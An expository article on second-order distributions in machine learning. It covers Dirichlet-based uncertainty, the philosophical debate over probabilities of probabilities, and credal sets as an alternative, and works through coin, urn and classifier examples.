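# Second-order distributions over class probabilities: representing what a classifier does not know

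## What a single vector of class probabilities leaves out

A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over probability distributions. In machine learning, it describes how much evidence supports a classifier's predicted probabilities, which is separate from the values of those probabilities. Bayesian statisticians have long placed distributions over unknown chances, such as the chance that a particular coin lands heads. Deep learning researchers took up the idea more widely from about 2018, when several groups began training neural networks to output such a distribution directly. Much of the interest comes from uses like medical diagnosis and autonomous driving, where a person could step in if warned that a prediction rests on little evidence.

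### Classifiers and the probability simplex

A probabilistic classifier takes an input x and returns K non-negative numbers that sum to 1, one for each possible class. Given a photograph, a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and foxes might return (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Such a vector, written θ, is a first-order distribution, meaning a probability distribution over labels. Neural networks usually produce it with the softmax function, which exponentiates the network's K raw scores and divides each result by the sum of the results.

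The vector estimates the true conditional distribution p(y|x), which nobody observes. This distribution gives the probability of each label y among all cases that share the input x. If a third of the patients with a certain set of test results have a disease, then the true probability of disease given those results is 1/3, whatever the classifier returns. Training pushes the estimate towards the truth by using proper scoring rules, losses whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports its true belief. Even so, predicted probabilities tend to be biased in practice, according to *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a paper presenting a software library for uncertainty methods.

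The set of all possible vectors θ is the probability simplex. With two classes it is a line segment, because the first probability determines the second. With three classes it is a filled triangle. Each corner gives one class probability 1, the midpoint of each edge splits the probability evenly between two classes, and the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The vector for the photograph above lies inside the triangle, towards the cat corner. For any number of classes, an ordinary classifier maps each input to a single point of the simplex.

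### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if we knew the true class probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about those probabilities, and it comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Even a perfect model of a fair coin can give only probabilities for heads and tails. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could find out from a dictionary.

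In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) attribute aleatoric uncertainty in classification to measurement errors, physical randomness, and the possibility that x does not contain enough information to explain y. Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute epistemic uncertainty to two sources. There may be too little training data to identify the best model of the chosen type, and the chosen type may itself be wrong. More data of the same kind fixes only the first problem. Most methods assume that the model type is right, largely because nobody has a workable way to quantify the chance that it is wrong.

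Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on how the problem is set up. Suppose two classes overlap on one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when a second is added. For a classifier given only the first measurement, the overlap is aleatoric, because more examples cannot remove it. Adding the second measurement removes the overlap but makes the learning problem harder, so more data is needed. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a particular choice of inputs, labels and model class.

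### Two coins

One coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and a second coin has never been tossed. A sensible forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss of either coin.

The Beta distribution, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters a and b, can express the difference between the two coins. Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning that every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. It is a common but disputed way to describe a coin about which one knows nothing. Bayesian updating adds 1 to the first parameter for every head and 1 to the second for every tail, so the tossed coin ends at Beta(501, 501) while the untossed coin stays at Beta(1, 1). The mean of a Beta distribution is a/(a+b), which is 0.5 for both coins. The variance is ab/((a+b)²(a+b+1)), which is 1/4,012 for the tossed coin and 1/12 for the untossed one, giving standard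 deviations of about 0.016 and 0.289. The central 95% of the probability lies between roughly 0.47 and 0.53 for the tossed coin, and between 0.025 and 0.975 for the untossed one.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a more extreme version of the example, in which one coin is certain to be fair. Averaging over the possible chances of heads again gives 1/2 for both coins. They quote the statistician Ronald Fisher's remark that not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal are "two quite different states of knowledge".

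A bet on a single toss cannot distinguish the two coins, because the probability of heads is the average of the possible chances, weighted by their plausibility, and that average is 1/2 for both. The coins differ in the probability that two tosses of the same coin land the same way. If the chance of heads is θ, this probability is θ² + (1−θ)². Averaged over a distribution of θ with mean 1/2, it equals 1/2 plus twice the variance, which is 0.5005 for the tossed coin and 2/3 for the untossed coin. New evidence also changes the two forecasts by very different amounts. Ten heads in a row would move the probability of heads from 0.5 to about 0.505 for the tossed coin and to about 0.917 for the untossed coin.

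Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that a decision-maker who must act now, on one outcome, needs only the average, and they note that Bayesians often make this argument. But many decisions can wait while a classifier hands the case to a doctor or a laboratory pays for more labels. More labels are worth buying for the untossed coin but are close to worthless for the tossed one.

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same contrast with two hypothetical sets of pictures. A classifier gives every picture in both sets probability 1/2 of showing a vase. The first set contains Rubin figures, drawings that can be seen as either a vase or two faces. The true probability is 1/2 for each of them, so its variance within the set is 0. The second set mixes clear vases with clear faces that the classifier has not seen enough data to tell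 apart. There the true probability is 0 for half the pictures and 1 for the other half, so its variance is 1/4, the largest possible for a mean of 1/2.

Calibration does not help distinguish the two sets of pictures. A classifier is calibrated in the ordinary sense if 70% of the inputs that receive probability 0.7 for a class belong to it, and likewise for every other probability. The output of 1/2 meets this condition on both sets.

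Choosing the vector differently does not solve this problem. With two classes, the vector amounts to one number, which is already used to report the chance of the label. Developers have tried training networks to return flat vectors for unfamiliar inputs, so that nearly equal probabilities serve as a warning. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) points out that a flat vector may then mean either that the input is unfamiliar or that it is familiar and lies where the classes overlap. The vector can be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them takes at least one more number.

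### Distributions over the simplex

A second-order distribution, written Q, spreads probability over the whole simplex, representing how plausible each vector θ is as the true one. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) explains why an ordinary classifier lacks this information. Training selects one hypothesis and discards all the others, including those that would have fitted the data about as well. One would want to know how much the discarded hypotheses disagree about a new input, and Q records this.

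Averaging θ under Q gives the mean prediction, m = E_Q[θ]. This is a first-order distribution, and a label has this distribution if we draw θ from Q and then draw the label from θ. The spread of Q around m represents epistemic uncertainty. If Q puts all its probability on a single vector, it is a point mass and has no spread. Treating an ordinary classifier's output as the true class probabilities amounts to using a point mass for Q.

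A second-order predictor maps each input x to a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over vectors of class probabilities instead of a single vector. This distribution may be narrow for one photograph and wide for another.

Even with two classes, distributions with the same mean can have very different shapes. Wimmer and colleagues plot several distributions over the probability of the positive class, four of which have mean 1/2: a normal distribution, the uniform distribution on [0.3, 0.7], the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and an even mixture of two point masses, one at 0 and one at 1. The two uniform distributions have standard deviations of about 0.115 and 0.289, and the mixture has one of 0.5. The mixture describes a forecaster who is sure that the input determines the label but has no idea which label it is, as with the mixed set of vases and faces. Computing separate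 scores for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from such distributions requires further choices, and the usual ones rely on entropy. Some researchers don't weight the candidate vectors θ at all and instead keep a credal set, a set of vectors that all count as possible.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) distinguish three levels, with observed labels at level 0, vectors θ of class probabilities at level 1, and distributions Q over those vectors at level 2. There is a true label at level 0 and a true vector at level 1, but no true distribution at level 2, because Q describes a state of knowledge. Two analysts with different data or prior assumptions can reasonably arrive at different distributions for the same input.

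The coin example also makes the classifier's task look easier than it is. We can toss a coin many times and count the heads, but a training set usually contains a given photograph at most once, with one label, and a single label gives very little information about a probability. Bengs and colleagues explain that learning algorithms get round this by assuming that nearby inputs have similar class probabilities, so that the labels of neighbours stand in for repeated tosses. The spread of Q for an input therefore depends on which inputs the model treats as near, as well as on how much data it has.

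### The Dirichlet distribution

A distribution over a simplex could have any shape, and a network can output only finitely many numbers. Most work therefore restricts Q to the Dirichlet family, which extends the Beta distribution from two classes to K. A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter α_k per class. With S = α_1 + … + α_K, its density at a vector θ is

f(θ) = Γ(S) / (Γ(α_1) ··· Γ(α_K)) · θ_1^(α_1−1) ··· θ_K^(α_K−1),

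where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. The fraction in front only makes the total probability equal to 1. The product of powers sets the shape.

Under Q, the probability of class k has mean m_k = α_k/S and variance m_k(1−m_k)/(S+1), where S, the concentration, is the sum of the parameters. The proportions among the parameters determine the mean prediction, and S determines how tightly Q gathers around it. Doubling every parameter leaves the mean unchanged and roughly halves the variances when S is large. In the coin example, S is 1,002 for the tossed coin and 2 for the untossed one, which gives the variances found above, 0.25/1,003 and 0.25/3.

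Three examples with three classes show the range:

| Distribution | S | Mean prediction | Standard deviation per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, 1, 1) | 3 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.236, 0.236, 0.236 |
| Dir(20, 20, 20) | 60 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.060, 0.060, 0.060 |
| Dir(18, 1, 1) | 20 | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.065, 0.048, 0.048 |

All the exponents in Dir(1, 1, 1) are zero, so its density is flat across the triangle. It is the three-class version of the untossed coin. Dir(20, 20, 20) has the same mean but is concentrated around the centre, where its density is about 25 times the flat value. At the point (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), its density is less than a hundredth of the flat value. The probability that some class has a true probability above one half is 3/4 under Dir(1, 1, 1) and less than 2% under Dir(20, 20, 20). A forecaster with the second distribution is confident that the three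 classes are about equally likely.

Dir(18, 1, 1) puts most of its mass near the corner of the first class. It gives about 92% probability to that class having a true probability above 0.8, against 4% under the flat distribution. Its concentration is only a third of that of Dir(20, 20, 20), yet its largest standard deviation is nearly the same, because the factor m_k(1−m_k) shrinks as the mean approaches 0 or 1. The spread in units of probability therefore depends on both the concentration and the mean.

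These shapes correspond to the three behaviours that Malinin and Gales wanted from a network that outputs Dirichlet parameters. Q should be sharp at a corner for a familiar, clear input, sharp at the centre where classes overlap, and flat for an input unlike the training data. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021), a survey of such methods, gives a small example using measurements of three iris species. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the network placed all its density between those two corners. For a point far from any data, it returned an almost flat distribution, while an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks still favoured two of the species. The example illustrates the aim, but three test points on a toy dataset are weak evidence that trained networks generally achieve it.

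The usual training of a softmax classifier fits the mean of a Dirichlet distribution but not S. If each α_k is the exponential of the network's raw score for class k, the Dirichlet mean is the softmax output, as Malinin and Gales observe. Adding the same constant to every raw score multiplies every α_k, and therefore S, by a common factor. That factor cancels in the softmax output, which does not change. For example, adding about 3 to each score turns Dir(1, 1, 1) into Dir(20, 20, 20). The usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax output, so it does not favor either of these distributions over the other. S can be computed from any trained classifier's scores, but nothing in the training has tied it to the amount of evidence.

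### What the Dirichlet family cannot express

A Dirichlet distribution over K classes has K parameters. The mean prediction accounts for K−1 of them, leaving a single number, S, to determine everything else about the shape of Q. An unrestricted distribution over ten classes has 45 free variances and covariances, but in a Dirichlet with a given mean, S determines all of them.

Suppose a forecaster knows that a photograph shows a cat with probability exactly 0.5 but has no idea how the other half divides between dog and fox. The variance for cat should be 0, and the variances for dog and fox should be large. No Dirichlet distribution has these variances. With mean (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the variances are always in the ratio 4 : 3 : 3, so the variance for cat approaches 0 only as S goes to infinity, and the other two then approach 0 as well.

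The Dirichlet distribution also restricts covariances. For two different classes j and k the covariance is −m_j·m_k/(S+1), which is always negative, so when one class has a higher probability, every other class has a lower one on average. *Generalized Decomposition Priors on R2* (2024), a paper on prior distributions for regression, lists this among the reasons to look beyond the Dirichlet family. In classification, the restriction is a problem whenever classes come in groups. A forecaster may be unsure whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, but quite sure that if it is a dog, husky and malamute are equally likely. The probabilities of husky and malamute then rise and fall together, which a Dirichlet distribution cannot represent.

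The family also cannot represent more than one peak inside the simplex. If all the parameters exceed 1, the density has exactly one peak, at the point with coordinates (α_k−1)/(S−K). If they are all below 1, the density rises towards the corners from a minimum in the interior. Suppose half the models that fit the data give an input the vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the other half give (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The mean is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which none of the models predicts. Matching both this mean and the variance of the first class's probability requires S of about 1.67, which gives the parameters (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). This density is highest at the corners, where neither group's prediction lies. It also gives the second class's probability a standard deviation of about 0.24, although every model puts that probability at 0.2.

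How often this matters in practice depends on how real predictions disagree. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, say that the predictive distributions of deep networks are rarely Dirichlet-shaped. They prefer to compute covariances directly from a sample of predictions, which preserves information about which classes the model confuses. A Dirichlet gives two inputs with the same mean and the same S identical covariance matrices, even if their sampled predictions disagree in different ways.

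Some families of distributions are more flexible than the Dirichlet. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) uses a mixture of up to K Dirichlet distributions, which can have several peaks. The positions of the peaks are constrained because all the components share the same base parameters and each adds the same extra amount to a different class. The logistic-normal distribution, which passes a Gaussian vector through the softmax function, allows a much wider range of covariances. Malinin and Gales considered bothRicher options in 2018 but chose the plain Dirichlet because its formulas are tractable. With a Dirichlet, the network needs only K outputs, the same number as an ordinary classifier, and the mean and variances can be computed with simple arithmetic, without sampling.

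## Choosing between a probability vector, a second-order distribution and a set

A Dirichlet distribution takes little computation, but some statisticians and philosophers have doubted the need for a second level of probability. They point out that it makes no difference to a single decision. Other critics agree that one probability vector is not enough but find a second-order distribution too definite, and would use a set of vectors instead.

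### Why the spread drops out of a single decision

Suppose a doctor chooses an action a, the patient turns out to belong to class k, and the resulting loss is ℓ(a, k). Given true class probabilities θ, the expected loss is Σ_k θ_k·ℓ(a, k). The doctor does not know θ and therefore averages over Q:

E_Q[Σ_k θ_k·ℓ(a, k)] = Σ_k E_Q[θ_k]·ℓ(a, k) = Σ_k m_k·ℓ(a, k).

Each loss ℓ(a, k) is a fixed number, so the expected loss of an action is linear in the class probabilities θ. Averaging it over a second-order distribution therefore gives the expected loss under the mean prediction m. Two distributions with the same mean rank all the actions identically, however much their spreads differ.

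Leonard Savage, who built a theory of rational choice on subjective probability, argued against second-order probabilities because they collapse into ordinary ones. If an event's probability is itself uncertain, averaging gives the event an ordinary "composite" probability, and every bet on the event depends only on that number. Savage also worried about a regress, since if we may have probabilities about probabilities, nothing obvious stops us from adding a third level, and then a fourth. He still understood the appeal of second-order probabilities, because people feel sure of some of their probabilities and unsure of others, and give up the unsure ones when the two conflict. His own theory could not express this difference.

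The computer scientist Judea Pearl agrees about single bets. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013, written in the late 1980s), he considers a coin from a dishonest gambler's basement. Someone who must bet on the next toss, with no idea which way the coin might be biased, can only bet as though it were fair.

### Where the spread changes a decision

The derivation covers only one outcome, and the variance of θ matters when there are two or more. If θ is the chance of heads, the probability of two heads in a row is E_Q[θ²], which equals m² plus the variance of θ. This probability is 1/4 for a coin known to be fair and 1/3 for a coin described by Beta(1, 1), so a ticket that pays 1 on two heads is worth more for the second coin.

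The variance of Q also determines how much the forecast changes after an observation. After one head, the probability of another is E_Q[θ²]/E_Q[θ], which equals the mean m plus the variance divided by m. For the fair coin, the variance is zero, so the forecast stays at 1/2 however many flips are observed. For the second coin, it rises to 2/3 after one head.

The difference becomes large when many outcomes share the same unknown θ. Suppose a hospital has 60 beds and expects half of 100 similar patients to need one. If the probability of 1/2 is exact and the patients are independent, the hospital runs out of beds about 2% of the time. If every value of the common probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, it runs out about 40% of the time. The expected number of patients needing a bed is 50 in both cases.

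The spread also affects the value of more data. Suppose a forecaster scores 1 for correctly calling the next toss and 0 otherwise. Without practice tosses, the expected score is 0.5 for either coin. A practice toss adds nothing for the fair coin, but with the Beta(1, 1) coin the forecaster can call whatever came up and be right with probability 2/3, so the toss adds 1/6 to the expected score. A second practice toss adds nothing, because it either confirms the first call or leaves the forecaster indifferent. A third raises the expected score to 0.7, and knowing the coin's chance of heads exactly would raise it to 0.75. For the coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, one more practice toss adds about 0.0005.

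If a classifier can abstain for a fixed loss, abstention is just another action, and the derivation above applies unchanged. The spread matters when the benefit of referring a case depends on θ. Suppose a wrong label incurs a loss of 1 and a specialist knows θ but cannot see the label. For the fair coin, the specialist is wrong half the time, as the classifier is, so referral doesn't help. For the Beta(1, 1) coin, the specialist is wrong only a quarter of the time on average, so the classifier should accept a loss of up to 1/4 for the referral. But if the specialist can run a test that reveals the label, referral reduces the expected loss by 1/2 for both coins, and the spread is irrelevant again.

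Pearl discusses a medical case from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient at a referral clinic has a 10% chance of gastric cancer because 10% of the clinic's patients have it. A doctor may want to ask many questions before ordering an endoscopy, and may then reasonably order one even if the probability is still 10%. Pearl adds a patient who refuses to answer any questions. More questions would not change the doctor's belief about this patient, but the doctor is no more confident in the 10% than before. The spread of a second-order distribution depends on what the doctor does not know, while the value of waiting also depends on whether the doctor can find it out.

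### What a probability of a probability is about

These examples suggest a reply to the collapse objection, based on an analysis by Bruno de Finetti that Savage favoured. Someone who thinks the order of the tosses is irrelevant has ordinary probabilities for sequences such as heads-heads-tails. De Finetti proved that, if the sequence can continue indefinitely, these probabilities are exactly those that would result from drawing θ from some Q and then repeatedly tossing a coin whose chance of heads is θ. On this account, Q summarises first-order beliefs about many outcomes, which is why it seems redundant when there is only one.

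Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, argues more generally that the marginals of a joint distribution can always replace higher-order probabilities. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) describes higher-order probabilities as conditional expectations. In a classifier, θ would be the probability of each label given some unobserved variable, and would vary with that variable.

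De Finetti's analysis also greatly weakens the regress argument. If a forecaster cannot decide between several distributions Q and puts weights on them, the predictions for any number of tosses of one coin depend only on the weighted average of those distributions, which is again a single Q. A third level affects predictions only if there is another layer of repetition, such as many coins from one mint, where tosses of one coin give information about the others.

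However, *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) observes that the hierarchy must end either in an exact measure or in unmeasured indeterminacy. The paper asks why, if it ends in an exact measure, anyone should be certain of the distribution Q over θ while being uncertain of θ. A small error in Q can change a decision just as a small error in θ can.

θ can be read as a frequency in the world or, as Baron proposes in *Second-order probabilities and belief functions*, as the probability one would assign given further information. It cannot be the forecaster's own present degree of belief. Uchii (1973) shows in *Higher Order Probabilities and Coherence* that a coherent person whose probability for h is p must be certain that it is p, so Q would always be a point mass.

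Both readings need a rule that connects the levels. One such rule is Miller's principle, under which the upper-level probability of an event, given that its lower-level probability is p, is also p. Averaging over p then gives the mean prediction. In 1980, the philosopher Brian Skyrms defended higher-order degrees of belief against the charge that they are illegitimate or trivial.

Pearl makes the second reading concrete by treating uncertainty about a probability as knowledge of conditions that may well hold and would change it. In his example, the gambler's coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads with probability 0.6, and a 10% chance of landing heads with probability 0.4. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.045. Evidence can widen this distribution as well as narrow it. Proof that the gambler tampered with the coin would rule out the fair case,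 leaving the mean at 0.5 but raising the standard deviation to 0.1.

The spread of the second-order distribution depends on which conditions one counts. Pearl imagines a hidden bell that will ring if and only if the coin lands heads. If the bell counted as a condition, the probability of heads would jump to 0 or 1 depending on the bell, and the spread would be as large as possible, though nothing about the coin had changed. He therefore counts only direct causes of the event and of the observations at hand. Without some such restriction, one can get any spread from the same mean.

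Pearl concludes that second-order probabilities need no special notation, because a causal model already determines how its predictions would change given new facts. This is true of models that list causes explicitly. An ordinary neural network doesn't, so its developer needs another way to determine how much its predicted probabilities could change.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes described the same idea as the stability of a probability. He compared the probability that a penny will land heads with the probability that there was once life on Mars. Someone might put both at 1/2, but a few more tosses would hardly affect the first, while one discovery could change the second greatly. Jaynes introduced propositions A_p, each stating that the probability of A is p regardless of any other evidence, and put a probability distribution over them. *The Ap Distribution*, an online essay, calls this "a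 way to give a probability about a probability". A reader's comment on the essay identifies Jaynes's distribution with the usual Bayesian distribution of an unknown parameter, which seems correct. The Mars example adds a reason to keep track of the distribution's spread for an event that can never be repeated.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg described choices that neither a vector nor a second-order distribution can explain. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. When a bet pays $100 for drawing the chosen colour, many people prefer red to black. When it pays $100 for drawing either of two colours, many of the same people prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. The first choice requires red to be more probable than black, but the second requires black to be more probable than red, because yellow is in both options. No vector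 fits both choices, and no second-order distribution Q does either, because the expected payoff of a single bet depends only on the mean of Q.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) calls this behaviour "deliberate and orderly". He suggests that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

A set of probabilities can account for these choices. If the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, but 1/3 for red-or-yellow and 2/3 for black-or-yellow. Someone who compares bets by their lowest probability of winning therefore chooses red over black and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow, as most people do. This doesn't settle whether the choices are rational, and Savage held that people who notice an inconsistency in their preferences should remove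 it.

### The case for credal sets

Credal sets put no weights on their vectors and are usually closed and convex. A convex set includes every weighted average of its members. An event's lower probability is the smallest that any member assigns to it, and its upper probability is the largest.

Supporters of sets argue that even a flat second-order distribution Q is a definite belief. Under Beta(1, 1), the probability that a coin's chance of heads exceeds 0.9 is exactly 0.1, so someone who holds this belief should accept a bet on it at better than 9 to 1. A person who knows nothing about the coin has no grounds for those odds. The flat distribution would suit someone with substantial knowledge, such as that the coin came from a mint whose coins have evenly spread chances of heads.

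In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) similarly object that a uniform distribution cannot distinguish ignorance about the classes from a belief that they are equally likely. A second-order distribution separates the two, but the same problem then arises one level up, as with the mint.

A flat distribution also depends on how one describes the problem. Someone who knows nothing about the chance θ of heads also knows nothing about the chance θ² of two heads in a row. A flat distribution over θ gives θ a mean of 1/2, but a flat distribution over θ² gives θ a mean of 2/3, which makes heads twice as likely as tails. The number of classes matters too. A flat distribution over the probabilities of cat, dog and fox gives cat a mean of 1/3, but if dog and fox are merged into "not cat", a flat distribution gives cat a mean of 1/2.

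Bayesians have a partial answer in Jeffreys' prior, which for a coin is Beta(1/2, 1/2). Jeffreys designed it to be invariant under reparametrisation, so Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) are mistaken when they object in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* that it is not. They are right that it can violate the likelihood principle. The prior depends on whether the experimenter planned to stop after a set number of tosses or a set number of heads, so two people with identical data can reach different conclusions. It is also no less definite than the flat prior, since it makes a chance of heads above 0.9 about twice as probable as the flat prior does.

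Manchingal and colleagues add that evidence sometimes supports a group of classes without favouring any one of them. If a test rules out cat, a credal set can contain every vector that gives cat probability 0. A second-order distribution must also specify how plausible each split between dog and fox is. When scoring uncertainty, some researchers nevertheless take it as an axiom that the uniform Q is the most uncertain.

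### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a way to let a set learn from counts. His imprecise Dirichlet model starts from all Dirichlet distributions with parameters α_k = s·t_k, where s is a fixed positive number and t can be any vector inside the simplex. Suppose n observations include n_k from class k. Each starting distribution then gives class k a mean of

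(n_k + s·t_k)/(n + s).

Letting t_k range from 0 to 1 gives a lower probability of n_k/(n + s) and an upper probability of (n_k + s)/(n + s). For 6 successes in 10 trials and s = 2, the bounds are 6/12 and 8/12.

| Data | Lower probability | Upper probability | Mean from a Beta(1, 1) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 success in 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 6 successes in 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
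| 60 successes in 100 | 0.588 | 0.608 | 0.598 |

With no data the interval is 0 to 1, the closest a forecast of the next outcome can come to expressing total ignorance. The interval also does not depend on how many classes the other outcomes are divided into. With a uniform Dirichlet prior, by contrast, if 6 of 10 photographs show cats, the probability that the next one does is 7/12 with two classes and 7/13 with three.

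The interval from 0.50 to 0.67 is a range of mean predictions, not a range of plausible chances of success. Each mean comes from a distribution with its own spread. For instance, a Beta(1, 1) prior gives a Beta(7, 5) posterior, whose central 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.83. Walley's model therefore combines both kinds of representation in a set of second-order distributions.

The choice of s is hard to justify from ignorance. With s = 1, the same data give an interval from 0.55 to 0.64. With s = 2, every distribution in the model gives a probability of at least 2/3, before any tosses, that the first two tosses will match, which is a strong assumption for a model meant to represent ignorance.

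Another weakness, noted by Caprio and colleagues, is that the model does not become less precise when data contradict expectations. Suppose an analyst expects mostly heads and restricts the prior mean to between 0.7 and 0.8, with s = 10. After eight heads in 10 tosses, the posterior mean lies between 0.75 and 0.80. After no heads in 10 tosses, it lies between 0.35 and 0.40. Both intervals have width 0.05, though the second result should make the analyst doubt the starting assumptions.

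### What sets cost

A forecaster who allows every positive value of s, to avoid choosing one, can never learn anything. However many observations there are, a large enough s outweighs them, so 6,000 successes in 10,000 trials would still leave the interval running from 0 to 1. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (Hibshman and Weninger, 2021) lists this problem, known as belief inertia, among the standard difficulties of imprecise probability. Walley's model avoids it only because fixing s rules out most of the possible priors.

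Sets can also leave a decision open. Suppose a ticket costs 0.55 and pays 1 if the next trial succeeds. After 6 successes in 10 trials, buying it has an expected profit under some distributions in Walley's model and an expected loss under others. The forecaster needs a further rule, such as judging each option by its worst case, and different rules give different answers. Leaving the decision open is useful when a doctor can take over the case, but not much help when a car must either brake or keep going.

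Another difficulty on Hibshman and Weninger's list is dilation, in which new information makes a precise probability vague. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and E is an unrelated event whose probability e could be anything from 0 to 1. Heads has probability 1/2. A reliable witness then says whether it is true that the coin landed heads if and only if E happened. If it is true, the probability of heads becomes e. If it is false, it becomes 1 − e. Either way, the forecaster's probability for heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. Someone who judges bets by their worst case would pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads before hearing the witness, but nothing afterwards, so they would have to refuse free information to keep that bet.

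Bayesians take this as a reason to keep a single Q and improve it. They can take a prior from similar problems, or put a distribution on the prior's parameters. Manchingal and colleagues grant that such hierarchical models can address some of their objections, but note that they require a lot of computation in large problems. If the choice of prior is still in doubt, an analyst can repeat the calculation with several priors and see whether the decision changes, which in practice is close to using a credal set.

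Another drawback of a set is that it has no weights. Pearl makes a similar point against Dempster–Shafer theory, which also produces intervals. He imagines a defective machine whose output is 49% double-headed coins, 49% double-tailed coins and 2% fair coins. The probability of heads for a coin from this machine is 1/2, but nobody would have much confidence in that number until the coin had landed once on heads and once on tails, which would prove it fair. By Pearl's account, the Dempster–Shafer interval misses this change because the model is precise, so the interval has no width even at the start. Q captures the change, with a standard deviation of 0.49 before the tosses and 0 after them. A credal set of the coin's possible chances would also shrink, from the whole interval to the single value 1/2, but at the start it would not show that fair coins are rare.

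Hibshman and Weninger try to repair credal sets by adding sets of confidences about confidences. They conjecture that if these higher-order sets contain every possible probability function, the highest level converges to a uniform distribution over the original set. If they are right, adding these levels leads to much the same flat distribution that credal sets were meant to avoid.

### Several Dirichlets in one credal set

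Caprio and colleagues combine credal sets with neural networks that output Dirichlet parameters. In their first method, credal deep evidential classification, they train several copies of a network from different random starting points. For each input, each network produces a virtual count of supporting examples per class. Adding 1 to each count gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and the method keeps only its mean. The credal set consists of all weighted averages of these means.

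Caprio and colleagues describe this as treating the Dirichlets as ordinary first-order distributions, and hope to avoid the known problems with using a Dirichlet's spread to measure epistemic uncertainty. The mean retains some information about the amount of evidence. Counts of (8, 1, 0) give a mean of (0.75, 0.17, 0.08), while counts a tenth as large give (0.46, 0.28, 0.26). But counts of (0, 0, 0) and (100, 100, 100) both give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so only disagreement between the networks could show which of those inputs was unfamiliar.

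For most inputs, the method is meant to return the smallest group of labels to which every vector in the credal set gives at least, say, 95% probability. If the true distribution lies in the credal set, the group contains the true label at least 95% of the time. If total uncertainty is too high, the method abstains and reports whether the excess is mainly aleatoric or epistemic. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which reaches its maximum of log₂ K bits when all K classes are equally likely. Its upper bound on total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any network's vector plus log₂ of the number of networks.

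With that added term, the bound reaches its maximum once there are as many networks as classes, and the method must abstain, as Caprio and colleagues note. With two classes, it can therefore use only one network without abstaining. The term also inflates the epistemic score. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the average score rose by 0.844 when the number of networks went from three to seven, and by 0.357 from seven to ten. The natural logarithms of 7/3 and 10/7 are 0.847 and 0.357, so nearly all of the growth comes from the number of networks, whether or not they disagree more. Caprio and colleagues instead attribute it to the diversity of a larger ensemble.

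An indecisive classifier can give a group of labels so large that it almost always contains the right answer but is almost useless. On handwritten digits, three networks with different architectures gave groups of about 1.4 to 2.3 labels out of 10. On CIFAR-100, three of the four architectures gave groups of more than 98 labels out of 100.

The second method, interval deep evidential classification, needs only one network and builds an interval around each class probability, with a factor d controlling the width. For the vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.08, 0.02) and a target of 95%, the smallest group of labels that reaches the target is the first three, which have a total probability of 0.98. The method sets d to account for the gap between 0.95 and 0.98, which gives d ≈ 1.58 and an interval from 0.47 to 0.86 for the first class. The interval depends only on the vector and the target, so it cannot supply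 the information that a single vector lacks. Two inputs with the same vector get the same interval even if one prediction is based on a thousand examples and the other on none.

### Matching the representation to the decision

A probability vector is enough for a one-off decision with known losses, including when abstaining is an option with a fixed loss. It is also the easiest of the three to check, because observed labels provide a direct test of its probabilities.

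A second-order distribution is useful when a decision involves several outcomes with the same unknown probabilities, or when the forecaster can learn more before acting. The forecaster can use its weights to calculate the value of another label or a referral. It requires a prior, which matters most when data are scarce.

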